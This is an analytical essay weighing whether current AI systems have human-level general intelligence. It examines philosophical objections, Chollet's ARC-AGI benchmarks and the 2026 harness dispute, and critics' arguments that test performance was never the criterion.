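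Chen and colleagues are open to an objection because they call intelligence a "functional property", which different materials can realise. If the function is only to turn questions into good answers, a lookup table of answers is intelligent. To exclude the table, they need to define the function to include how a system gets from the question to the answer. But then a system's workings bear on whether it is intelligent, and Chen and colleagues can't rely on behaviour alone.

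Maudlin also argues that people reason soundly, without bias, when they consider how a language model was made in judging whether it is intelligent. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough if she learns that many people have been making convincing imitations and that some may be on the shelf. Similarly, people infer intelligence in one another partly because they know they are dealing with another human, who probably does things in much the same way as they do. With a language model, they know that engineers built it to produce humanlike text.

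This is the best of the objections, and it weakens the demand for consistency. People share a biology with a stranger but not with a model, and that difference is relevant. They can learn a lot about a stranger from a few minutes' conversation because they can guess the stranger's other abilities from knowing what people are like. The same conversation with a model supports fewer guesses, for the reason Sühr and colleagues gave about IQ tests. So Chen and colleagues can't say that machines have earned the verdict merely by matching the evidence people accept from each other.

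They can still say that machines have supplied much more of it, and over a far wider range of tasks. Maudlin won't accept this. When another reader asked whether sufficiently good performance could ever persuade him, he said no, and added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what he has to show. His fruit example supports a closer inspection, but inspecting the fruit might show that it is real.

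In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that although nobody fully understands how the human mind works, engineers know how language models work because they designed them to predict the next piece of text. Since this explains the models' behaviour, he sees no need to attribute intelligence to them. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues similarly, comparing the models to stage magicians. However good the trick, the audience knows that it isn't magic, because the methods aren't of the right kind.

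Both confuse knowing how engineers trained a model with knowing what it learned. Biologists know that natural selection shaped the human brain by favouring whatever helped people's ancestors to reproduce, but they can't work out from this how anyone solves an equation. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* article, admits that researchers built these systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci's standard is also too strict. He wants evidence of behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain. If neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely, people would fail that test too.

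### Goals, learning and bodies

Several philosophers think a generally intelligent system must have its own goals. Chen and colleagues agree that models mostly act when a user asks them to, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only those who came with questions. Will Conner, on Daily Nous, found this much too quick. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to pursue them. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) developed the point, arguing that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so a general system must work out for itself what is worth doing. If it can't, the general intelligence belongs to the person using it. On this account, the oracle is a poor example because the Greeks believed a god with purposes spoke through it.

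The objection doesn't distinguish between the goals someone is given and the intermediate goals she sets to reach them. A barrister argues for whichever client hires her, and nobody thinks her less intelligent because someone else chose the side. But she would be a bad barrister if she couldn't choose her own intermediate goals, such as which witness to discredit. Another contributor to Leiter Reports pointed out that reasoning models already set such subgoals, keep track of them and backtrack when one fails. He added that companies have commercial and safety reasons not to let their products invent larger goals. So Chen and colleagues' conclusion still holds, although the oracle does little to support it, because an oracle that only answered questions might never need to plan anything.

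Their reply about learning is weaker. Children learn a word or a concept from a few examples, whereas a language model needs a vast quantity of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but anyone who soon needed a partner for an unfamiliar game would pick the faster learner. General intelligence is supposed to cover unfamiliar tasks, so speed of learning is part of it. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, thinks the gap is so large that children and models must be learning in different ways. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to take in the whole internet.

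Chen and colleagues could have given a better answer by separating the original training from what a trained model does next. Training is far less efficient than human learning. But a trained model can often pick up a new pattern from a handful of examples, and Astra learned most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the typical person. This answers much of the objection for short tasks, but not for skills that take months to acquire, because the model doesn't keep what it learns from one session to the next.

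Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, raised a different problem with learning from text. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. Models train on the opinions, so their training data lacks those reasons, and Leiter reports that law professors find the models decide cases more like law students than judges. One of his readers replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The reply succeeds, and Leiter's comparison supports it, because law students have general intelligence.

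The last dispute is over whether intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues say that requiring one is anthropocentric. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. But Hawking grew up with a working body and fell ill as a young man. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but a body may still be needed to acquire it. Conner adds that, in the serious version of the objection, intelligence requires only a way to act on the world and learn from what happens, so a nonhuman body such as an octopus's would be enough.

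Daniel Story found a deeper problem, which is that Chen and colleagues reject embodiment for being anthropocentric but define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, which is itself an anthropocentric standard. The alien on the radio may well be intelligent, but if it can't do what people do with their hands, it may not meet their definition. They could answer that controlling a hand isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to say what makes a task cognitive, and Feser complains that they never do. If "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence", their definition of general intelligence is circular.

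Story's objection succeeds against the argument as it stands. Chen and colleagues could repair the argument by claiming only that models are general across the tasks that people do with words, symbols and a screen. That is still a large claim with good evidence for it, but it is narrower than the claim that AI has human-level intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short response to their article, treats human-level intelligence as a loose collection of related abilities, so that AI has it in one sense but not in another.

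## The view that tests should be rewritten as systems improve: the ARC-AGI series

Chen and colleagues accuse critics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. François Chollet, who worked at Google when he devised the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, openly makes his tests harder as machines improve, and considers this sound measurement. Similarly, an optician needs smaller letters once a patient can read the bottom line of an eye chart, and using them doesn't change what good eyesight means. But if the optician had promised to declare anyone who could read the bottom line healthy, the smaller letters would look like a trick. So it matters what Chollet and his colleagues said about each test before machines passed it.

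### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that with enough training data, or enough knowledge written in by hand, a program can excel at almost any fixed task and still be unable to learn the next one. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top players, but within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, people who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

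Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for a single task:

intelligence = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the training examples show. Priors are what the learner already knew that helps with the task, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. The full formula also includes the skill level reached and averages over many tasks.

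Suppose Ana and Ben learn an unfamiliar card game until they play equally well. In made-up units, the generalisation difficulty is 20 and both start with priors of 10. Ana needs 10 units of experience, so she scores 20 ÷ (10 + 10) = 1. Ben needs 90, so he scores 20 ÷ (10 + 90) = 0.2. Their skill is now the same, but by this measure Ana is five times as intelligent. Suppose instead that Ben had learned as fast as Ana, but only because years of playing a very similar game had given him priors of 90. He would still score 20 ÷ (90 + 10) = 0.2, because the formula adds priors and experience together.

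Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because Chollet defined its terms using the length of the shortest program that solves a task, an incomputable quantity that Legg and Hutter also used. His test avoids this problem by keeping the formula's denominator, which covers prior knowledge and practice, small for everyone. Vahdati and colleagues describe the puzzles as relying only on ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a handful of examples. If nobody brings much knowledge or gets much practice, the number of puzzles solved is a reasonable guide to efficiency.

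### Chollet's criterion for AGI

Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) that AGI will be here when creating tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible".

The wording is fixed, but the tests that apply it have to change. Once machines can do one set of easy tasks, the only way to find out whether there are others they can't do is to try to write some. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical paper on the third test, calls the gap between current AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". The gap changes as AI improves, even though the goal stays the same.

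The criterion is much better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. A single task that most people find easy and a machine can't do shows that the machine falls short. Each test the machine passes makes AGI more believable but can't confirm it, because somebody might still think of another test. Chollet's sentence doesn't specify how long designers must fail before they should give up, or how easy a task must be to count as easy. Readers can still gauge whether the criterion is close to being met by looking at how long each new test lasts before machines pass it and how hard it is for ordinary people.

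### Two sets of puzzles

One ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives two worked examples. In each, the first grid contains straight red lines, and the second has light-blue diamonds drawn symmetrically around those lines. The test-taker has to work out the rule, then draw the diamonds on a new grid of red lines. The test-taker gets two attempts, and an attempt with even one wrong cell earns no credit.

The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. Chollet said they had gone from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). Models had improved enormously on other tests over those four years, so this was good evidence for his claim that training data can give a system skill without the ability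 to handle something new.

Scores rose when systems began to use more computing on each puzzle. The best open-source entry in the 2024 competition scored 53.5 percent using test-time training, which briefly retrains the model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within ARC Prize's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. The larger run cost about $4,500 per puzzle, according to Vahdati and colleagues. For comparison, the average online worker in a New York University study solved 77 percent of a public set of the puzzles.

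Chollet called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks, which earlier GPT models could not. He also wrote in ARC Prize's post that passing ARC-AGI did not mean achieving AGI, and that the next version might reduce o3's score to below 30 percent. The foundation had offered $600,000 for a score of 85 percent, but o3 couldn't win it because the prize required an efficient, open-source system.

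ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and credited the first test with pinpointing the moment "when AI moved beyond pure memorization" (ARC Prize, 2025). The new puzzles kept the same format but needed more steps, each depending on the one before. For instance, a solver might have to move several shapes and then recolour each one according to where it landed. People took about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first set. ARC Prize tried the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept only those that people could solve, but the average person scored 60 percent.

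The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03 percent, at a computing cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Commercial models, which were not bound by the competition's budget, did much better. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 percent at $13.62 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of system scored far lower on the second test than on the first, and took this as a sign of a fundamental limitation in combining rules. The limitation turned out to be temporary, because ten months later competition entries were scoring above 85 percent on the same kind of puzzle with modest computing.

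ARC Prize suspected that developers had achieved part of this improvement by training models on puzzles like those in the test. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC-AGI style, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions, perhaps millions of times. ARC Prize's evidence was a passage of Gemini 3's reasoning. Models receive ARC-AGI grids as numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt didn't mention the test or which colour each number stands for. Gemini 3 still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the standard ARC-AGI colour code.

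This is good evidence that ARC-AGI puzzles were well represented in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden ones. Training on similar puzzles still counts against the model on Chollet's measure of intelligence, though, because the formula has experience in the denominator.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and how to win by trying things. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go" to limit the value of existing knowledge. They published only 25 of the 135 games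 and made the hidden ones deliberately different, so that training on the public games would help less.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, which serves as a measure of experience. Thinking is free. On each level, the AI's score is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels also count for more. Suppose that in a five-level game an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. The levels have weights of 1 to 5, so its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ 15, or about 47 percent.

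ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says "Humans score 100%," meaning that people could solve every game, not that a typical person could solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two finished it, even if most testers failed it. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games. The human baseline also excludes anyone who didn't finish the level, so an AI that beats it is doing better than a typical successful player, which is harder than beating a typical person.

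Three weeks after the launch, ARC Prize changed the human baseline. According to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), each level originally compared AIs with the second-best human player, and from 14 April with the median player. If the second-best player needed 8 actions and the median player 12, an AI that took 12 would have scored 44 percent under the old rule and 100 percent under the new one. The change made the test easier when hardly any AI could play it. The best model at release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, according to the technical paper.

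### The dispute over the harness

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8 percent. This puzzled the company, because Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to ARC Prize's standard harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some short notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to reconstruct its plan after each action from whatever moves and notes remained.

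OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

ARC Prize chose a plain harness because of what it found before the launch, when it hired researchers to build more elaborate ones around three public games. These worked very well on some other games and not at all on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concluded that scores obtained with a specially built harness mostly measure its builders' ingenuity, and that a future AGI wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding".

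That is a good argument against the Duke harness, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's settings, which contain nothing about the games and only let the model keep its earlier reasoning, as the human testers could. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result of its own experiment, and it used the public games, which ARC Prize considers too easy and too exposed to measure progress.

ARC Prize removed this weakness in September, when it tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on games it had kept private. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9 percent with the "provider adapter", ARC Prize's name for the setup that uses OpenAI's memory features, at a cost of $18,817. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Remembering its earlier work evidently helped Astra much more than thinking longer about each move.

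OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that TNW had made the same mistake, and gave the like-for-like scores as 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol. That is still a large improvement for a model released only months later.

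OpenAI also changed several figures in its launch post after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found changes to five metrics, including the rate at which Astra made things up, which went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. The ARC-AGI-3 figure had changed earlier, from 98.6 percent in a draft for journalists to 99.99 percent in the live post. That change may have an innocent explanation, since ARC Prize measured 98.6 percent at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9 percent two settings lower, and OpenAI stated in its post that it reported the best score at any effort. Choosing the best of several runs makes a model look better, but the difference here is about one point, compared with 37 points between the two harnesses.

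The standard harness tests a model's note-taking as well as its play, and the provider adapter tests the model together with its developer's memory system. ARC Prize also tried a third setup, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols. The human testers had no computer to program, so PRO-LONG compares a model with tools to people without them.

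The provider adapter gives the fairest comparison of the three for Chollet's question of whether a machine can learn something unfamiliar as efficiently as a person. With it, Astra used on average 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games, but it acknowledged that the leading models' results did not match this expectation. Once a model learns how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

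Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $340 per game, assuming it covered all 55 games in the set, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Chollet's formula doesn't count money, however, and AI prices have been falling fast. A more important gap between this result and the formula is that action counts measure the experience a player gains during the game but not what the player knew beforehand. ARC Prize tries to make prior knowledge useless by inventing unfamiliar games. But outsiders don't know how many similar games were in Astra's training data, so they can't tell whether it resembles Ana or the version of Ben who had spent years on something similar.

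### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85 percent on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 percent, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03 percent. All the winning systems are open source and run without an internet connection, so none could send the puzzles to a large commercial model. This weakens the suspicion that solving ARC-AGI-2 requires heavy spending on each puzzle.

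OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter, a result TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported in November. With the standard harness it scored 70.3 percent, behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 81.2 percent. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without one.

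Memory was important in the competition too. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, and the first prize for papers went to a method that keeps a complete history of the game and lets the model search it with code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard with an openly available language model on a single graphics processor. As it plays, the system writes files listing the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Its designers never retrained the model on the test games, so it kept what it learned during the test in its notes and working memory. Learning a game this way is close to what Chollet wanted to measure, although the team had used reinforcement learning beforehand to make the model better at the task.

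The next test, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. In September ARC Prize had said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. It noted that the ARC-AGI-3 games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and a definite way to win.

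### Has ARC Prize moved the goalposts?

Most of the record supports ARC Prize. The 2019 paper described the first test as a work in progress and listed its weaknesses. Chollet announced a second version in 2022, when the best systems could solve only a small share of the first. In December 2024 he denied that passing ARC-AGI-1 would amount to AGI, although by then o3 had done well on it. The technical paper on ARC-AGI-3 defined beating that test as matching human action efficiency on hidden games the system had never seen. When Astra did this with the provider adapter, ARC Prize wrote that it "clears this bar".

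ARC Prize added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and said it had made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The launch announcement doesn't include that caveat, but the technical paper supports it indirectly. The paper defines AGI as covering every skill that people can learn, and it states that progress would make new versions of the benchmark necessary. Anyone who read it in April had reason to doubt that 135 small games could show whether a system was AGI.

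However, ARC Prize encouraged people to read a lot into the scores. Its announcement put the human score of 100 percent beside AI's 0.26 percent, and in its paper it hoped the leaderboard would help the public sense how close models were to human-level general intelligence. If a score near zero showed that AI was far from AGI, a score near 100 should be some evidence that it is closer. The high score can fairly count for less, just as failing an eyesight test shows that someone is unfit to drive but passing one doesn't show that they can drive. ARC Prize seems to accept that a high score is some evidence, since it called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization".

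The rule changes mostly helped the machines. The new baseline in April made high scores easier to get. In September ARC Prize agreed to publish results from both harnesses, although it had planned to keep such aids off its official leaderboard. According to a note on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but the foundation published Astra's results even though every run cost more than that. However, ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. This requirement goes slightly further than its original reason supports, because the paper's objection in April was to help designed for a particular task, and general-purpose memory is not that kind of help.

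Chollet's criterion has been harder to uphold than the rules. It refers to tasks that are easy for regular humans, but each new test has been harder for them than the last.

| Test | Time a person needs | Average person's score | Time until an AI reached about 85 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 30 seconds a puzzle | 77 percent | Five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 5 minutes a puzzle | 60 percent | Eleven months |
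| ARC-AGI-3 | Usually a few minutes a game, at most about 20 | 48 percent (OpenAI's estimate) | Five months, with the provider adapter |

The human scores are not strictly comparable, because the first two count solved puzzles while the third also penalises wasted moves, and the samples of people differed. Even so, a test on which the average person gets about half marks is hard to describe as "easy". The last column also depends on the harness, since no model had reached 85 percent with the standard one by December. With those reservations, designers have to make tasks harder for people to make them hard for machines, and the new tasks don't stay hard for as long. This is roughly what one would expect if Chollet's criterion were close to being met.

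ARC-AGI-4 could depart from Chollet's 2024 criterion entirely, depending on the kind of invention it tests. Most people can make up a game for a bored child out of two train tickets and a coat button, and if machines turn out to be bad at tasks like that, the test will fit the criterion. But almost no one can find a new idea in mathematics, and machines have lately been doing rather well at that kind of task. If ARC Prize sets tasks that most people can't do either, a machine's failure will no longer count against it under the criterion, and anyone who cites that failure as proof that AGI hasn't arrived will be using a new standard. The human results in 2027 will therefore help show whether the test still fits the criterion.

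## The view that passing tests was never the criterion

ARC Prize and Chen and colleagues interpret the scores very differently, but both think good enough tests can provide evidence of general intelligence. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus think this misunderstands what the term meant. They published a short reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* in February 2026, and Marcus posted a longer version in his newsletter. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, discount the tests for a different reason. They argue no score could mark a turning point, because the effects of AI depend on how people adopt it.

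### The reply to Chen and colleagues

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write that researchers introduced the term AGI to mean robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that others later weakened it to mean high scores or economically useful work. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills from their real-world context, and that developers can train for them. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) quotes Capraro's summary of this last point, that the same output can come from "totally different epistemic pipelines".

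The argument about benchmarks has plenty of support. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, use the bar exam to illustrate the problem of construct validity. A student who passes will probably make a competent lawyer, but a model that passes may deal badly with a nervous client. Riemer and Peter also quote the creators of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from experts in many fields, who wrote that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". The creators gave this caveat before any model had passed. No leading model scored above 8 percent when the exam came out in early 2025, and the best had reached only 38.3 percent a year later.

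Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, add that low scores can mislead as well as high ones, because a model's training may not have covered the material. An intelligent adult who has never studied Portuguese will still fail a Portuguese exam.

Chen and colleagues could accept most of this, because they rely on many kinds of evidence rather than a single test. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer that even success across many tasks isn't enough. That claim depends on their argument about processes, which they illustrate with two experiments.

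### Pigeons that recognise people

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained five pigeons with more than 1,200 colour slides, about 80 in each session. Roughly half the slides showed at least one person. The people varied in age, dress and number, and some were far away or partly hidden. The birds got food for pecking at slides with people in them. They learned to tell these slides from the others, and could still do so with photographs they had never seen.

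Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that this success does not imply "abstraction, transfer, or flexible reasoning beyond the trained context". Herrnstein and Loveland concluded almost the opposite, writing that "an animal readily forms a broad and complex concept" when its situation demands one. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, a 2022 review by Pusch, Clark and colleagues, opens with that line. Pusch and colleagues regard success with new photographs as the hallmark of learning a category, because a bird can't have memorised a picture it has never seen.

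They also think pigeons can probably learn abstract concepts. In one experiment, pigeons learned to judge whether two pictures were the same or different. Birds that practised on 152 pairs a day, drawn from a set of 232 pictures, could do this with new pictures, but birds trained on a much smaller set could not. Transfer depended on how varied the training was, so pigeons are a poor example of animals that can't transfer what they learn.

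A pigeon that pecks at a photograph of a person may be doing something much simpler than recognising one. When experimenters later cut up and scrambled the photographs, they found that pigeons classified them by small local features rather than by the arrangement of the whole figure. This supports the point that similar behaviour can hide different processes. But the experimenters still found the difference by observing behaviour. They changed the pictures carefully and counted pecks, which told them much more about the process than testing the pigeons on one fixed set of pictures.

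### People and models judging the news

The second illustration comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* by Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), who gave six language models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked them to label each outlet reliable or unreliable. The researchers compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose trained staff assess outlets on matters such as corrections and ownership. The models correctly labelled between 85 and 97 percent of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, and two of the six labelled about a third of those unreliable.

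Loru and colleagues tested the models with each outlet's homepage and with only its web address. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Google's Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models had evidently relied mostly on what they already knew about each outlet rather than on reading and judging the page, although people also rate familiar newspapers by name. A test on newly founded outlets would show whether the models can judge an outlet from its page.

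Loru and colleagues then put 50 Italian volunteers and a system of Gemini agents through the same procedure. Each chose five criteria from a list of six, ranked them, looked at a homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Nearly all the people and agents put factual accuracy first. The agents next favoured transparency about ownership, which the volunteers rarely chose. The volunteers paid more attention to manipulative language and professional writing.

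Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say this research showed that models often matched human evaluators' verdicts while using different criteria. They add that people frequently withheld judgment when the evidence was thin, whereas the models stayed confident. Neither description fits the experiment with the volunteers very well. The models agreed with NewsGuard's experts, but the agents gave an unreliable rating to 77 percent of the outlets that the volunteers trusted, so the verdicts differed as well as the criteria. The volunteers also had to answer yes or no, which left them no way to withhold a verdict, and the paper's main text reports no measure of confidence.

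The volunteers' verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable outlet but struggled with the reliable ones. As Loru and colleagues acknowledge, the agents' emphasis on ownership is closer to professional fact-checking than the volunteers' emphasis on style. A Scientific American article on the research claims that models often match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". The experiment supports much less than that, since people and agents agreed on the most important criterion. The models were also fairly modest even for 2025, and none was a reasoning model.

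### What the early definitions required

The historical claim is about half right. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that breadth, adaptation and robustness are central to Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition. Breadth and adaptation are, because the definition requires success in a wide range of environments and the agent has to learn about each one by acting in it. But the definition doesn't guarantee robustness, because its formula is a weighted average of rewards, and an agent can have a high average despite failing completely in some environments.

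Suppose, for simplicity, there are only ten environments, all weighted equally. One agent earns 0.6 of the possible reward in every environment, so it scores 0.6. Another earns the full reward in seven and nothing in the other three, so it scores 0.7. Legg and Hutter's formula ranks the second agent higher, although most people would call the first more robust.

Legg and Hutter's formula also measures only an agent's behaviour and ignores its internal workings. A lookup table that earned the same rewards as a thinking person would get the same score. The formula therefore can't be used to support the argument that similar behaviour isn't enough for intelligence.

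Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s, offers better evidence for this view. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* quotes him asking for "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as well as the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Self-understanding is at least partly about what goes on inside a system, and few people would say that a benchmark score establishes it. But Goertzel prefaced his description with "loosely speaking" and didn't say what degree would be reasonable.

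Other research definitions share this emphasis. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares several and finds that adaptation, learning and transfer recur in them, while a single impressive demonstration counts for little. One of these, from the AI researcher Pei Wang, defines intelligence as adapting to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. However, OpenAI adopted the economic definition back in 2018, long before a language model could do much paid work.

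Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also cite Hendrycks and colleagues as reaffirming the original standard. This is an awkward choice because the definition of AGI in that paper gives systems a percentage score on a battery of tests, and Marcus helped write it. He has also published his own lists of tasks that would show AGI. Passing tests may never have been the whole criterion, but it has been a large part of it for some of the critics.

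### Claims that later results have overtaken

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also listed what models could not do in early 2026, and several items are out of date. They acknowledged that models had solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but noted that such problems can stay open because few people have worked on them. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they attributed the solutions mainly to rapid search and the recombination of known techniques. A lack of attention can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026, because mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The charge of recombination is harder to assess, because human proofs also depend heavily on known techniques. The charge would be more informative if critics said what a proof without recombination would look like.

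They also wrote that models struggled with long-horizon reasoning, which takes many connected steps. By December, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their claim that models could not generalise reliably to new situations has also weakened. GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games about as efficiently as people, or more so, when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

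Some of the list still holds. Astra scored much lower on those games with the standard harness, which fits the complaint that models depend on the software around them. Relying on general-purpose memory is a mild form of that dependence, though. Models still work mostly on goals people give them. A model that forgets what it learned when a session ends also lacks part of what Goertzel asked for.

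### Could evidence about mechanism ever be enough?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write that similar behaviour gives no insight into whether a system is capable of judgment, error correction or reliable generalisation. But these abilities have observable effects. If the process matters because it produces such abilities, enough varied tests should eventually reveal whether it is there, as they did with the pigeons. If it matters regardless of what the system can do, no behaviour could ever count, and critics need to specify which process would be enough.

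*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) treats text generation as a walk on an enormous graph of linguistic transitions, in which a language model moves from one piece of text to the next without forming beliefs or a model of the world. The paper lists seven differences between language models and people: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value.

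Describing what a model does as a walk on a graph doesn't establish that the model lacks beliefs. A game of chess is also a walk on a graph, from one position to the next, whether the player is a grandmaster or someone moving at random. The two players differ in how they choose the next move, which the graph doesn't specify.

Some of the seven differences do predict failures that anyone could check. A system that has learned only which words go together might say that banning umbrellas would keep the streets dry, because umbrellas and wet streets are often mentioned together. A system without metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, should be about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite a 2025 study of medical questions in which models kept giving correct answers when key information was missing, but became unstable after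 minor changes. One would expect this kind of failure from a system that recognises questions without working through them, and experiments that alter familiar questions test for it directly.

If these failures come from how language models work, they should persist in better models of the same kind. If they become rare, either the models now work differently or the way they work was never the obstacle. The critics don't say how rare the failures would have to be before they accepted this.

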